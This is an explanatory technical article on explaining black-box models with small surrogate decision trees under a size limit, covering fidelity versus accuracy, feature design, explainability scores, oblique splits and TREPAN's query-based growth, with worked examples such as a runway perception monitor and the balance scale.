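# Small decision trees as explanations of black-box models: fitting them under a hard limit on size

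## What does it mean to explain a black-box model with a small decision tree?

A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that ends in an answer. A surrogate tree is a decision tree that imitates another model, usually a black-box model such as a large neural network, which people can study only by giving it inputs and looking at its outputs. If the tree has only a few questions, a person can read all of it, and if its answers nearly always match those of the black-box model, that person has learned something about how the model behaves. But a closer imitation generally takes more questions, so a common approach is to fix a limit on the size of the tree first and then look for the best imitation within that limit.

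### A tree for a runway monitor

Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021) give an example from aviation in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*. An aircraft taxies itself along a runway, using a camera-based perception module to estimate its distance from the centreline. A separate program, the monitor, decides whether the aircraft can trust that estimate. The monitor receives the time of day, the type of cloud and the plane's starting position, and it outputs "alert" or "no alert". One of several trees they found for the monitor says that the camera can be trusted at any time of day if the plane starts within 0.5 m of the centreline, and in the morning if it starts up to 2.5 m away.

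The rule fits into a tree with a three-way question about position and a two-way question about time:

```
Distance from the centreline at the start?
├── under 0.5 m ......... no alert
├── 0.5 m to 2.5 m ...... Time of day?
│                         ├── 8 am to noon ..... no alert
│                         └── any other time ... alert
└── 2.5 m or more ....... alert
```

A plane that starts 1.2 m from the centreline at three in the afternoon follows the middle branch at the first question and the "any other time" branch at the second, where the output is "alert". A plane that starts 0.3 m from the centreline at the same hour gets "no alert" after the first question, so the time doesn't affect the output. Neither path uses the cloud type, although the monitor receives it as an input. The tree and the monitor gave the same output on 90% of the inputs that Torfah and colleagues sampled.

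The monitor is itself a decision tree, with more than 800 nodes, trained on 200 simulated runs. It shows why size matters, since nobody can hold 800 nodes in their head. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, a paper on a tool for querying decision trees, count decision trees as intelligible by nature "unless their size is large".

### Splits, leaves and the node budget

Each question in a tree is a split. A split applies a feature function, a test that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of branches, and sends the input down that branch. A leaf is an end node that gives the output. The depth of a tree is the largest number of splits on any path from the top to a leaf. The runway tree has two splits and a depth of 2. The node budget, B, is the largest number of splits the tree may have, and the user sets it before the search begins.

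Depth and the number of splits are different limits, and published tools differ in which one they use. R Documentation's *TreeSurrogate* describes a function for explaining models whose default maximum depth is 2, which allows at most three two-way splits. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, capped the splits at 15, the number in a complete two-way tree of depth four, though a lopsided tree with 15 splits could be much deeper.

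The number of leaves follows from the splits. Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, build trees with a small grammar that makes the count easy to see. Construction starts from one empty node. Filling an empty node with a split that has $b$ branches removes that node and creates $b$ new empty ones, a net gain of $b - 1$. Filling an empty node with an output turns it into a leaf and creates nothing. When no empty nodes remain, a tree with $m$ splits, whose branch counts are $b_1, \dots, b_m$, therefore has

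$$\text{leaves} = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} (b_j - 1).$$

For the runway tree this gives 1 + (3 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 4, which matches the drawing. In their appendix, Torfah and colleagues list finer tests, with four ranges of distance and three periods of the day. Expressing the same function with those tests still takes two splits but gives 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 leaves, some of which repeat an output. Since each leaf stands for one rule, the reader has six rules to take in instead of four. With a budget of B splits, a tree has at most $1 + B(b_{\max} - 1)$ leaves, where $b_{\max}$ is the largest number of branches in any available test. If every split is two-way, the limit is B + 1.

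### Fitting the tree to the model's outputs

To explain a black-box model with a tree, one chooses a set of inputs, runs the model on each, and fits the tree to the model's outputs as if they were the right answers. In the runway case, one would draw combinations of time, cloud and starting position, and record whether the monitor raises an alert for each. One doesn't need to know whether the camera was actually reliable on those occasions. Torfah and colleagues also assume no access to the data behind the monitor.

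Craven and Shavlik already worked this way with neural networks. Their program, TREPAN, first runs the network on the examples it was trained on and uses the outputs as labels. It then generates more inputs wherever it needs more information. They pointed out that the method doesn't depend on the network's architecture and would work equally well for other opaque models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers.

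A 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, still describes the same substitution, with the black-box model as a "teacher". It notes that exact methods for finding the best tree for a set of labelled data can also find the best surrogate tree if the teacher's outputs replace the true labels. Surrogate fitting differs from ordinary learning mostly in the supply of data, because anyone who can run the model can label another thousand inputs, while a hospital can't produce another thousand diagnosed patients on demand.

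The tree depends on which inputs are used to fit it. Suppose an airport handles nearly all its traffic before noon. A sample spread evenly over 24 hours would give the night far more influence on the tree than its share of traffic warrants. Any claim about how well a tree imitates a model therefore applies to a particular distribution of inputs.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the tree and the black-box model give the same output. Accuracy is the share on which a model gives the true answer. Write $f$ for the black-box model, $T$ for the tree, $y(x)$ for the true answer on input $x$ and $D$ for the distribution. Then

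$$\mathrm{fid}(T) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[T(x) = f(x)], \qquad \mathrm{acc}(T) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[T(x) = y(x)].$$

Torfah and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues both measure fidelity, the tree's agreement with the black box, but they call it "correctness" and sometimes "accuracy", which can mislead readers. The 90% for the runway tree is its fidelity, and doesn't measure how often an alert was justified.

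A made-up case shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that a monitor is right on only 60 of 100 runs, and a tree imitates it closely:

| | Monitor right | Monitor wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree gives the same output | 57 | 38 | 95 |
| Tree gives the other output | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The tree's fidelity is 95%. It is right on 57 runs where the monitor is also right and on 2 where the monitor is wrong, so its accuracy is 59%. The tree explains the monitor well, partly because it reproduces 38 of the monitor's mistakes, but it is nearly useless for telling when the camera works.

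There is a simple bound behind these numbers. The tree and the model can differ in being right only on inputs where their outputs differ, so

$$|\mathrm{acc}(T) - \mathrm{acc}(f)| \le 1 - \mathrm{fid}(T).$$

If a tree has 95% fidelity to a monitor with 60% accuracy, the tree's accuracy must be between 55% and 65%. A tree that was right on 90 of the 100 runs would have to differ from the monitor on at least 30 of them.

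Craven and Shavlik measured both accuracy and fidelity on held-out data. On a set of heart-disease records, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the surrogate tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1% of the records. A tree that a standard learning program fitted to the true labels was right only 71.0% of the time, so imitating the network produced the more accurate tree. On a set of DNA sequences, the surrogate was right 87.6% of the time but agreed with the network only 85.7% of the time, so it must have been right on some sequences that the network got wrong.

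Whether that last result is welcome depends on what the tree is for. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (Bewley, 2020) takes up an argument that Zhou made in 2004 and separates two aims. Someone who wants to replace the black box with a readable model should maximise accuracy. Someone who will keep using the black box and wants to understand it should maximise fidelity, and a surrogate that outperforms the original is then a bad sign, because it hides the original's failings. Bewley sees no coherent middle position. That seems right for any single input on which the model errs, since the tree cannot match both the model and the truth there.

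Conversely, high fidelity is not evidence that the surrogate has captured what makes the model good. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Some of the surrogates matched their network's output closely but predicted less accurately than linear models trained directly on the data. These surrogates were not trees, but fidelity and accuracy are separate measures for any kind of surrogate.

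Measuring fidelity as the share of matching outputs suits models that choose from a short list of labels. For numerical outputs, R Documentation gives an R-squared score, which is 1 minus a ratio: the variance of the differences between the tree's and the model's predictions, divided by the variance of the model's predictions. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists 34 works that score a surrogate by comparing its outputs with the black box's, using various measures. One variant computes fidelity separately for each class, which helps when one output dominates, because a tree that always outputs "alert" would have high overall fidelity to a monitor that nearly always does.

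### The problem in formal terms

Let $\mathcal{T}_B$ be the set of all trees that use the permitted feature functions and output labels and have at most B splits. The task is to find

$$T^* \in \arg\max_{T \in \mathcal{T}_B} \mathrm{fid}(T).$$

In practice the search maximises agreement on a finite sample of queries, which adds some sampling error. The user supplies the feature functions, the labels, the size limit and the distribution of inputs.

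With B = 0, the only trees are single leaves, and the best of them always gives the model's most common output. Its fidelity is how often the model gives that output. This is the baseline for any larger tree, so a fidelity of 0.90 is impressive if the baseline is 0.50 but less so if it is 0.88. Raising B never lowers the best achievable fidelity, because every tree that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one.

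Many methods charge for size instead of capping it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives the general form of such an objective, in which a weight λ sets the price of complexity against closeness to the model. For trees, with $m(T)$ the number of splits, one maximises

$$\mathrm{fid}(T) - \lambda\, m(T).$$

Suppose that the best trees with zero, one, two and three splits have fidelities of 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.91. With a cap of three splits, the search returns the three-split tree, even though the third split adds only one percentage point of fidelity. With a penalty of 0.05 per split instead, the scores become 0.60, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.76, and the search returns the two-split tree. A penalty of 0.15 would make it return the one-split tree.

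With a penalty, the search determines the tree's size, so nobody knows beforehand whether the tree will be readable. The user also has to decide how much fidelity one split is worth, which most people would find much harder than saying "no more than five questions". A penalty can also miss some good trees whatever the value of λ. However, it gives the search a reason to stop early, which a cap alone does not. A method can use both, and *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) combines a complexity penalty with a maximum depth.

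### Explaining the whole model or one prediction

The runway tree covers every plane at every hour. Other methods explain a single output, such as an alert the monitor raised for one plane this afternoon. The best known of these is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME generates variations on the input, runs the black-box model on them, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the variations closest to the input. In their experiments the simple model was linear, with a hard limit, K, on the number of features, but their definition also allows trees. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses tree-based surrogates in this role and measures fidelity only on samples generated around the chosen input.

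A local explanation is easier to produce because it needs to match the model only in one neighbourhood, and a feature that matters there may be unimportant elsewhere. For the plane that starts 1.2 m out at three in the afternoon, a local tree might need only a single split on position, but it would not describe how the model behaves in the mornings. A tree for the whole model also covers mornings but may smooth over regions where the model behaves unusually. A tree with 90% fidelity overall can be wrong about the model throughout some small region, so Ribeiro and colleagues' statement that global fidelity would imply local fidelity holds only when the agreement is complete.

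A whole-model tree also explains each single case by the path that the input takes. For the afternoon plane, the path is "between 0.5 m and 2.5 m from the centreline, and not in the morning, therefore alert". This explains the tree's output, and it applies to the monitor only where the two agree. State and colleagues therefore attach a fidelity to each leaf, the estimated probability that the black box gives the leaf's output for an input that ends up there. Overall fidelity is the average of these values, weighted by how many inputs reach each leaf. If a fifth of all planes reach the afternoon leaf and the monitor agrees with it only 60% of the time, the tree can still score 90% overall, provided that the other leaves average 97.5%, but the 60% is the relevant figure for the afternoon plane.

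## How do the features, their weights and their branches decide which trees are possible?

The feature functions, output labels and node budget that the user chooses before the search determine which trees it can return. If the rule the black-box model follows isn't among those trees, the search can't find it, however long it runs.

### The grammar

The grammar that Joshi and colleagues use to fill empty nodes has two kinds of rule. With N for an empty node and $b_i$ for the number of branches of feature function $f_i$, they are:

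$$N \to f_i[\underbrace{N, \dots, N}_{b_i \text{ times}}] \qquad\qquad N \to \ell$$

There is one rule of the left-hand kind for each feature function and one of the right-hand kind for each label $\ell$. The runway tree takes six steps:

```
N
position[N, N, N]
position[no alert, N, N]
position[no alert, time[N, N], N]
position[no alert, time[no alert, N], N]
position[no alert, time[no alert, alert], N]
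position[no alert, time[no alert, alert], alert]
```

The order of filling makes no difference to the finished tree. Joshi and colleagues' program always fills the leftmost empty node, which leaves fewer choices at each step without excluding any trees. But it never puts a label in the first node, so its results leave out the single-leaf trees, which set the baseline fidelity.

Torfah and colleagues search a slightly wider class, decision diagrams, in which several branches may lead to the same node. If the question about time belongs under two ranges of position, a tree needs two splits for it and a diagram needs only one, so a diagram can express more within the same size limit.

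A tree never needs to test the same feature function twice on one path. Suppose a path tests the time of day, follows the morning branch, and tests the time again further down. Only morning inputs reach the second test, so they all take its morning branch. Replacing that test with its morning subtree leaves the tree's outputs unchanged. The feature can still appear on two different paths. Joshi and colleagues use this argument to show that a finite list of features and labels gives only finitely many trees that behave differently, even without a budget.

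The features also put a ceiling on fidelity that a larger budget can't lift. Two inputs that get the same outcome from every feature function always reach the same leaf, so a tree must give them the same output. Call a group of such inputs a cell. The best that any tree can do in a cell $c$ is to give the model's most common output there, so

$$\max_T \mathrm{fid}(T) = \sum_{c} \Pr(c)\, \max_{\ell} \Pr[f(x) = \ell \mid x \in c],$$

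where the maximum is over trees of any size. In the finer version of the runway benchmark, clouds have 6 branches, time of day 3 and initial position 4, which makes 6 × 3 × 4 = 72 cells. A tree can separate all 72 with 16 splits: one on time at the top, three on position below it, and twelve on clouds below those. Raising B past 16 therefore can't improve fidelity. Only better features can.

### Features need not be raw inputs

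A feature function, which Torfah and colleagues call a predicate, has two parts. A feature computes a value from the model's inputs, and a partition divides the range of that value into branches. For example, they describe the plane's initial position as a value computed from latitude and longitude. A value such as "1.2 m from the centreline" is much easier to picture than a pair of coordinates.

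The same feature can be partitioned in several ways. Another of their black boxes is a neural network that predicts whether a theorem prover, a program that looks for proofs of logical formulas, will solve a given formula. For the average length of the clauses in the formula, they supply one partition that cuts at 2, another that cuts at 2 and 3, and a third that cuts at 1, 2 and 3. The search can then use a coarse partition in one tree and a fine one in another. Some branches can be wasted, because the ban on repetition applies to feature functions and not to the underlying feature. A path can test whether the average is at least 2 and later apply the four-way partition, and no input can then reach two of the four branches.

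Raw pixel values are no use as features in a tree meant to explain an image classifier, because nobody could interpret a split on the brightness of one pixel. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, fit local surrogate trees that split on whether a segment of the picture is visible or hidden. Their worked example, a photograph that a neural network labels "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability, has 11 segments and so 11 binary features. Whoever builds the tree must also choose how to hide a segment, and this choice can change the model's predictions without changing the wording of the splits. When Sokol and Flach hid all but one segment by painting each in its own average colour, the network still gave Eskimo dog 77%. When they painted the same segments black, its top answer became Siberian husky, at 59%.

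### How branches multiply the trees

Take the finer runway features and the two labels, "alert" and "no alert", and count the trees with exactly two splits and no feature repeated on a path. If the top split has $b$ branches and the second has $b'$, the second can hang from any of $b$ places. The tree then has $b + b' - 1$ leaves, each with one of two labels, so the pair gives

$$b \cdot 2^{\,b + b' - 1}$$

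trees. There are six ordered pairs of features:

| Top split | Second split | Places for the second | Leaves | Labellings | Trees |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clouds | Time | 6 | 8 | 256 | 1,536 |
| Clouds | Position | 6 | 9 | 512 | 3,072 |
| Time | Clouds | 3 | 8 | 256 | 768 |
| Time | Position | 3 | 6 | 64 | 192 |
| Position | Clouds | 4 | 9 | 512 | 2,048 |
| Position | Time | 4 | 6 | 64 | 256 |
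| Total | | | | | 7,872 |

If all three features were two-way, each ordered pair would give 2 × 2³ = 16 trees, for a total of 96. The gap widens with exactly three splits, where the actual features give 522,240 trees and two-way features would give 576. Some of these trees behave identically, since a second split whose leaves all have the same label does nothing, but a search still has to process them or find a way to skip them.

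Clouds appear in 7,424 of the 7,872 trees (94%) because each extra branch adds a leaf, and each leaf doubles the number of possible labellings. A feature with many branches therefore takes up most of the search, whether or not it helps to explain anything. The runway tree that reached 90% fidelity doesn't use clouds. Dropping clouds cuts the number of two-split trees to 448, but it may also lower the highest fidelity a tree can reach.

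The budget B does not reflect this difference, because a six-way split uses one unit, just as a two-way split does. With B = 2, a tree may have three leaves or nine.

### What the feature set does to fidelity: the balance scale

The Balance Scale data, another benchmark in the paper by Joshi and colleagues, concern a balance with a weight on each arm. The four inputs are the two weights and their distances from the pivot. By the law of the lever, the arm with the larger product of weight and distance goes down, and the balance stays level if the products are equal. If the user supplies a feature function that compares the two products, with one branch each for "left larger", "equal" and "right larger", a tree with one split and three leaves reproduces the law exactly.

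Joshi and colleagues supply only the four raw inputs. They divide each input's range, from $v_{\min}$ to $v_{\max}$, into three equal parts, as they do with every numeric feature.

To see how much this costs, let each of the four inputs be a whole number from 1 to 5, all 625 combinations equally likely, and let the black box obey the law perfectly. (Their black box was a small neural network trained on the data, so it may have made mistakes.) The left arm goes down in 288 cases, the right arm in 288, and 49 are level. The cuts put 1 and 2 in one branch, 3 in the next, and 4 and 5 in the last. Counting cases gives the best possible fidelities:

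| Permitted tree | Best fidelity |
|---|---:|
| A single leaf | 46.1% |
| One split on a raw input in thirds | 63.5% |
| Five splits on raw inputs in thirds | 72.5% |
| Any number of splits on raw inputs in thirds | 83.4% |
| One split on the comparison of products | 100% |

The one-split figure comes from a tree that uses only the left weight. If the weight is 1 or 2, the tree predicts "right", which matches 169 of 250 cases. If it is 3, the tree predicts "left", which matches 63 of 125. If it is 4 or 5, the tree also predicts "left", which matches 165 of 250. The total is 397 matches out of 625.

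The 83.4% ceiling comes from applying the formula above to 3⁴ = 81 cells. One of these cells contains the 16 cases in which all four numbers are 4 or 5. The left arm goes down in 5 of these cases, the right arm goes down in 5, and the arms are level in 6, so a tree can match the law in at most 6 of the 16. Adding up the largest count in each cell gives 521 matches.

If each raw input had five branches, one per value, a tree could reproduce the law, but it would not be small. Any two of the four numbers are not enough to determine the answer, because some values of the other two balance the scale and others tip it. Every path must therefore test at least three inputs, which takes at least 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 splits.

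A user who supplies a cleverer feature, such as the comparison of products, must already suspect that the model compares products. The one-split tree then tests that suspicion. If a network trained on these data agreed with the tree on only 80% of inputs, the network would have learned something other than the law of the lever. Low fidelity with raw inputs is harder to interpret, because the model may be complicated or may follow a simple rule that the features can't express.

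### Cutting a range into equal parts

Dividing a feature's range into equal thirds sets the cut points automatically, so nobody can be accused of choosing them to flatter the result. But the cut points then depend only on the two extreme values in the data. Suppose monthly incomes run from $0 to $90,000 but 98% of people earn less than $30,000. The first branch receives 98% of the inputs, so a split on income can only separate out the remaining 2%. Cutting at percentiles, so that each branch gets a third of the people, avoids this but gives odd-looking thresholds.

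In the heart-failure benchmark, Joshi and colleagues list three branches for each of the yes-or-no features smoking, diabetes and anaemia. If the data code these as 0 and 1, splitting the range into equal thirds sends the zeros to the first branch and the ones to the last, leaving the middle branch empty. With two labels, an empty leaf can take either one, which doubles the number of trees without changing any tree's predictions. In their diabetes-risk benchmark, they give yes-or-no symptoms two branches, which is more sensible.

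Cut points chosen by hand can also prevent a tree from separating groups that the black box treats differently. Torfah and colleagues trained a neural network on invented loan applications in which most people aged 18 to 29 were refused, as were most people aged 30 to 49 who earned less than $6,000 a month. For the surrogate, they cut income at $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, but age at 35 and 60. Suppose two applicants earn $7,000 a month, one aged 28 and the other 32. In the training data, most people like the first were refused, but no such rule applied to people like the second. Because both applicants are under 35 and earn over $6,000, every permitted tree gives them the same prediction unless their credit scores or numbers of dependants fall on different sides of a cut. If the network learned this pattern, a tree with these features must misdescribe the network's decisions for one of the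 two groups. Some search methods avoid guesswork by taking their thresholds from a larger reference model.

### The explainability score

Two trees can have the same number of splits and still differ in how welcome they are to the reader. Joshi and colleagues let the user give each feature a weight, a positive whole number that is higher for features the user would rather see. If a tree has $m$ splits, $w_j$ is the weight of the feature at split $j$, and W is the largest weight of any available feature, the explainability score is

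$$E(T) = (B - m)(W + 1) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j.$$

Each unused split adds W + 1 to the score, more than any used split can add. According to Joshi and colleagues, the score therefore ranks trees first by size, and by weights only when their sizes are equal.

A smaller tree doesn't always score higher, as the paper's own runway benchmark shows. The weights there are 1 for clouds, 4 for time and 3 for position, so W = 4, and the budget is B = 5. A tree with one split, on clouds, scores 4 × 5 + 1 = 21. A tree with two splits, on time and position, scores 3 × 5 + 4 + 3 = 22, so the larger tree wins.

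Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$E(T) = B(W + 1) - \sum_{j=1}^{m} (W + 1 - w_j).$$

A tree starts with B(W + 1) points, here 25, and loses 4 for each split on clouds, 1 for each split on time and 2 for each split on position. One split on time and one on position together lose 3 points, fewer than a single split on clouds. A tree with three splits, position at the top and time under two of its branches, loses 4 points and so ties with a tree that splits only once, on clouds. Although an unused split earns more than any used one, a smaller tree doesn't always score higher, because a bad feature in one of its splits can outweigh the points it gains from having fewer splits.

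For a smaller tree always to score higher than a larger one, the reward for an unused split has to exceed $W + (B - 1)(W - w_{\min})$, where $w_{\min}$ is the smallest weight. In the runway benchmark, this threshold is 4 + 4 × 3 = 16. With a reward of 17 instead of 5, the clouds tree scores 69 and the two-split tree scores 58.

A single split on clouds has six leaves, and so does the tree with time and position, so the reader has six rules to learn in both cases. The user has also said that they much prefer time and position to clouds. Choosing the second tree therefore seems quite reasonable, but the choice is a trade between size and features, not a strict order.

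There is a curious regularity in the runway weights. Each is 7 minus the feature's number of branches, so the charge for a split with $b$ branches is $b - 2$. Adding up the charges and using the formula for the number of leaves gives

$$E(T) = 26 + m - \text{leaves}.$$

Among trees with the same number of leaves, the one with more splits therefore scores higher, which is nearly the opposite of putting size first. In effect, the measure penalises leaves and reduces that penalty somewhat for splits. This may be deliberate, since Torfah and colleagues say their measure favoured features with fewer branches.

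When all the weights equal $w$, the score becomes B(w + 1) − m, which depends only on the number of splits. All features have equal weights in every benchmark that Joshi and colleagues report except the runway one. We can therefore learn a good deal from their experiments about the trade-off between fidelity and size, but very little about what happens when users prefer some features to others.

### Costs, and a preference for general concepts

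A weight expresses what a reader likes to see, but a feature may also cost something to measure. Take a tree for a medical model that uses a blood test. If the aim is only to read the tree, one can charge for the test wherever it appears, exactly as the rearranged score does. If a nurse is going to apply the tree to patients, the cost depends on how many of them reach the question:

$$\text{expected cost} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} k_j \Pr(x \text{ reaches split } j),$$

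where $k_j$ is the price of the feature at split $j$. A £50 test at the top of the tree costs £50 per patient, while the same test on a branch that a tenth of the patients reach costs £5 on average. A reader who never measures anything has no reason to care about the difference.

Someone has to supply a number for each feature when using either weights or costs. In *TREPAN Reloaded*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019) instead derive preferences among features from an ontology, a formal description of a subject that states which concepts fall under which. In their loan example, "gender" falls under "quality", which falls under "entity". They assume that people understand general concepts more easily than specific ones, so they change TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's tree-growing program, to give priority to features tied to general concepts.

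The method first gives each feature X an information content, which is low for general concepts:

$$\mathrm{IC}(X) = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{number of concepts under } X)}{\log(\text{number of concepts in the ontology})}.$$

The count of concepts under X includes X itself and an "empty" concept that falls under everything. The loan example has 13 concepts in all. "Entity" has a count of 12, so its information content is about 0.03, while "Loan applicant" has a count of 2 and an information content of 0.73.

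TREPAN chooses splits using information gain, which measures how much less mixed the model's outputs are within each branch after a split. The modified program multiplies this gain by 1 − IC(X). A general feature such as "entity" keeps 97% of its gain, while a specific one such as "loan applicant" keeps 27%, so the specific feature needs a raw gain about 3.6 times as large to be chosen. If the raw gains are 0.10 for the general feature and 0.30 for the specific one, the discounted gains are 0.097 and 0.081, and the program chooses the general feature.

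A feature that doesn't appear in the ontology gets a discounted gain of zero, however well it separates the outputs. The person who writes the ontology can therefore exclude any feature from the explanation by leaving it out. If the black-box model relies heavily on a feature that this person forgot, the tree has to describe the model's behaviour through other features, and the only sign of the omission will be lower fidelity.

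To find out whether the preference helps readers, Confalonieri and colleagues trained neural networks on heart-disease records and loan data, wrote an ontology for each subject (29 and 28 classes), and extracted trees with and without it. Because size alone could make a tree harder to use, they sorted the trees into groups of up to 10 splits, 11 to 20, and 21 to 30. People then worked with the trees in an online study. The journal version, *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2021), describes four tasks and reports response times, correct answers, participants' confidence, how easy they found the tree, and the similarity of their free-text answers. The trees grown with the ontology were significantly more understandable throughout and imitated the networks almost as closely.

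This is better support than most explainability scores have. For example, nobody appears to have asked readers whether they find the runway score of 22 easier to use than 21. Still, the evidence covers only two subjects and two hand-written ontologies. It also concerns how well people read a tree, and an easy-to-read tree can still describe its model badly.

### Oblique splits

All the splits so far test one feature at a time. An oblique split tests a weighted sum of inputs. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, define it for $d$ numeric inputs as the two-way question

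$$a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2 + \dots + a_d x_d + c > 0.$$

The coefficients $a_1, \dots, a_d$ are part of the test in an oblique split. The fitting procedure chooses them, and changing one can send an input to a different leaf. People often call them weights, but they are different from the feature weights in the explainability score. A feature weight is the user's opinion of a feature, fixed before the search, and it never affects which branch an input takes.

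For the balance scale, an oblique split can test whether left weight plus left distance exceeds right weight plus right distance, with "left" as the answer if it does and "right" if not. This single split on the raw inputs agrees with the law of the lever in 548 of the 625 cases (87.7%), more than any tree, of any size, that tests those inputs one at a time in thirds. If the inputs are replaced by their logarithms, the same kind of split picks out exactly the cases where left weight times left distance is larger than right weight times right distance, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original values.

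But a reader who took the first tree at face value would believe that a balance tips according to sums. The error is easy to spot here because every coefficient is 1 or −1 and most readers know the physics. Fitted coefficients are more likely to be numbers like 0.83 and −1.27, so the reader has to work out how a change in one input trades off against changes in the others.

Oblique splits also give the reader much more to take in. An ordinary two-way split on a number has a feature and a threshold, so five splits have ten items to read. An oblique split has $d + 1$ numbers. Panda and colleagues test their trees on control tasks with up to 32 inputs, where five oblique splits would contain 165 numbers. Both sets of five splits use the same amount of the node budget. TREPAN's m-of-n tests, which check whether at least m out of n conditions hold, also combine several features in one split, but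 each condition can still be read on its own.

Oblique splits also change the search, because their coefficients can take any real value, whereas a fixed list of feature functions leaves finitely many trees to compare. Panda and colleagues note that methods which choose oblique splits one at a time usually give poor trees. They represent the whole tree as a neural network and adjust all the coefficients together by gradient descent, the usual way of training such networks. On every classification data set they tried, the resulting trees were more accurate than those from the competing tree-learning methods. They measured accuracy on the true labels, which doesn't establish how faithfully such trees imitate a black box or whether anyone can read them.

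If an explanation allows oblique splits, it has to limit the number of non-zero coefficients in each split as well as the number of splits. A reader can draw a split on at most two inputs as a line on a sheet of paper, but a split on 32 inputs is hard to interpret, even if the tree has few nodes.

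## How is a small tree grown by questioning the black box?

The simplest way to fit a surrogate tree is to run an ordinary tree-learning program on a data set labelled with the black-box model's outputs. The standard program is CART, which dates from 1984 and grows a tree greedily. It picks the split that looks best at the top, sends the examples down the branches, and does the same in each branch, never revising an earlier split.

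To compare splits, the program needs a measure of how mixed the outputs at a node are. A common one is Gini impurity. If the model gives output $\ell$ on a share $p_\ell$ of the examples at a node, the node's impurity is

$$1 - \sum_\ell p_\ell^2.$$

The impurity of a node is the chance that two examples drawn at random from it, with replacement, have different outputs. The gain of a split is the node's impurity minus the average impurity of its branches, weighted by the number of examples each branch receives.

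Suppose that someone runs the runway monitor on 100 inputs and gets "no alert" 60 times and "alert" 40 times. The impurity at the top is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. Two splits are available:

| Split | Branch | No alert | Alert | Impurity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Position | Under 1 m | 45 | 5 | 0.18 |
| Position | 1 m or more | 15 | 35 | 0.42 |
| Time | Morning | 40 | 10 | 0.32 |
| Time | Any other time | 20 | 30 | 0.48 |

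Each branch receives half the examples, so the gain is 0.48 − 0.30 = 0.18 for position and 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08 for time. The program splits on position, and the tree now matches the monitor on 80 of the 100 inputs, up from 60.

Splits are chosen by impurity, even though the aim is fidelity, because a useful split can leave fidelity unchanged. For example, a node might have 80 "no alert" cases and 20 "alert" cases, and a split might send 50 of the "no alert" cases to one leaf and everything else to the other. Both leaves output "no alert", so the tree still matches the black box on 80 cases. But impurity falls from 0.32 to 0.24, and all the alerts are now in one branch, where another split may separate them. Under a node budget this can backfire, because if that split was the last one allowed, it used up the budget without improving fidelity.

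The program can stop when it reaches the size limit, or it can grow a larger tree and prune it back. The usual argument for pruning is that some splits become useful only after a few more splits are added below them, and a program that stops early may never add those later splits.

A tree's lower splits are chosen from little data. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) explains a model of diabetes risk that was trained on 404 patients with 384 features each. A complete binary tree with 15 splits has eight in its bottom row, so the fitting program would choose each of those eight from about 50 patients on average. With 384 features to try on 50 patients, some feature will separate the outputs well by coincidence. For a surrogate tree, the solution is to generate new inputs and run the black box on them.

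### TREPAN: asking where the answers are needed

Craven and Shavlik built TREPAN around this idea. They call the network an oracle because it answers any query from the program. Before choosing a split at a node, TREPAN counts the network's training examples that reach it. If there are fewer than a set minimum, which was 1,000 in their experiments, TREPAN generates inputs to make up the difference, so a node with 40 training examples gets 960 generated inputs.

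The new inputs must satisfy every split above that node. For a runway node below "1 m or more" and "not in the morning", the program draws a position of at least 1 m, a time outside the morning, and any type of cloud. It draws each value according to how often such values occur in the training data, using simple counts for categories and a smoothed curve for numbers. It draws the features separately, so it ignores most of the relationships between them.

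TREPAN uses m-of-n tests for its splits. The 2-of-3 test "at least 2 of *a*, *b* and *c*" would take five ordinary splits: one on *a*, one on *b* in each branch, and one on *c* in each of the two places where exactly one of *a* and *b* holds. To find such a test, TREPAN starts with the best two-way split on a single feature, then tries adding conditions one at a time. Each addition can leave $m$ as it is, which makes the test easier to pass, or raise $m$ by one, which makes it harder. TREPAN keeps the version that separates the outputs best.

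These tests make it harder to generate inputs, because an input can satisfy one in several ways. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven's doctoral thesis (1996), gives an example with a number $x_1$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a yes-or-no feature $x_2$, which is true half the time. To reach a certain node, an input needs $x_1 > 0.4$ and at least one of $x_1 < 0.6$ and "$x_2$ is true". Given the first requirement, the two alternatives have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2. The program chooses one to enforce, with probabilities in the same ratio (2/5 and 3/5), and leaves the other to chance. This makes $x_2$ true slightly too often, although Craven presents it as sampling from the correct distribution. The program makes $x_2$ true in 3/5 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 80% of its inputs, compared with 75% of the inputs that really reach the node.

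After each split, the program turns the new branches into leaves and decides which leaf to split next. It gives every leaf $n$ a priority:

$$f(n) = \mathrm{reach}(n) \times (1 - \mathrm{fidelity}(n)),$$

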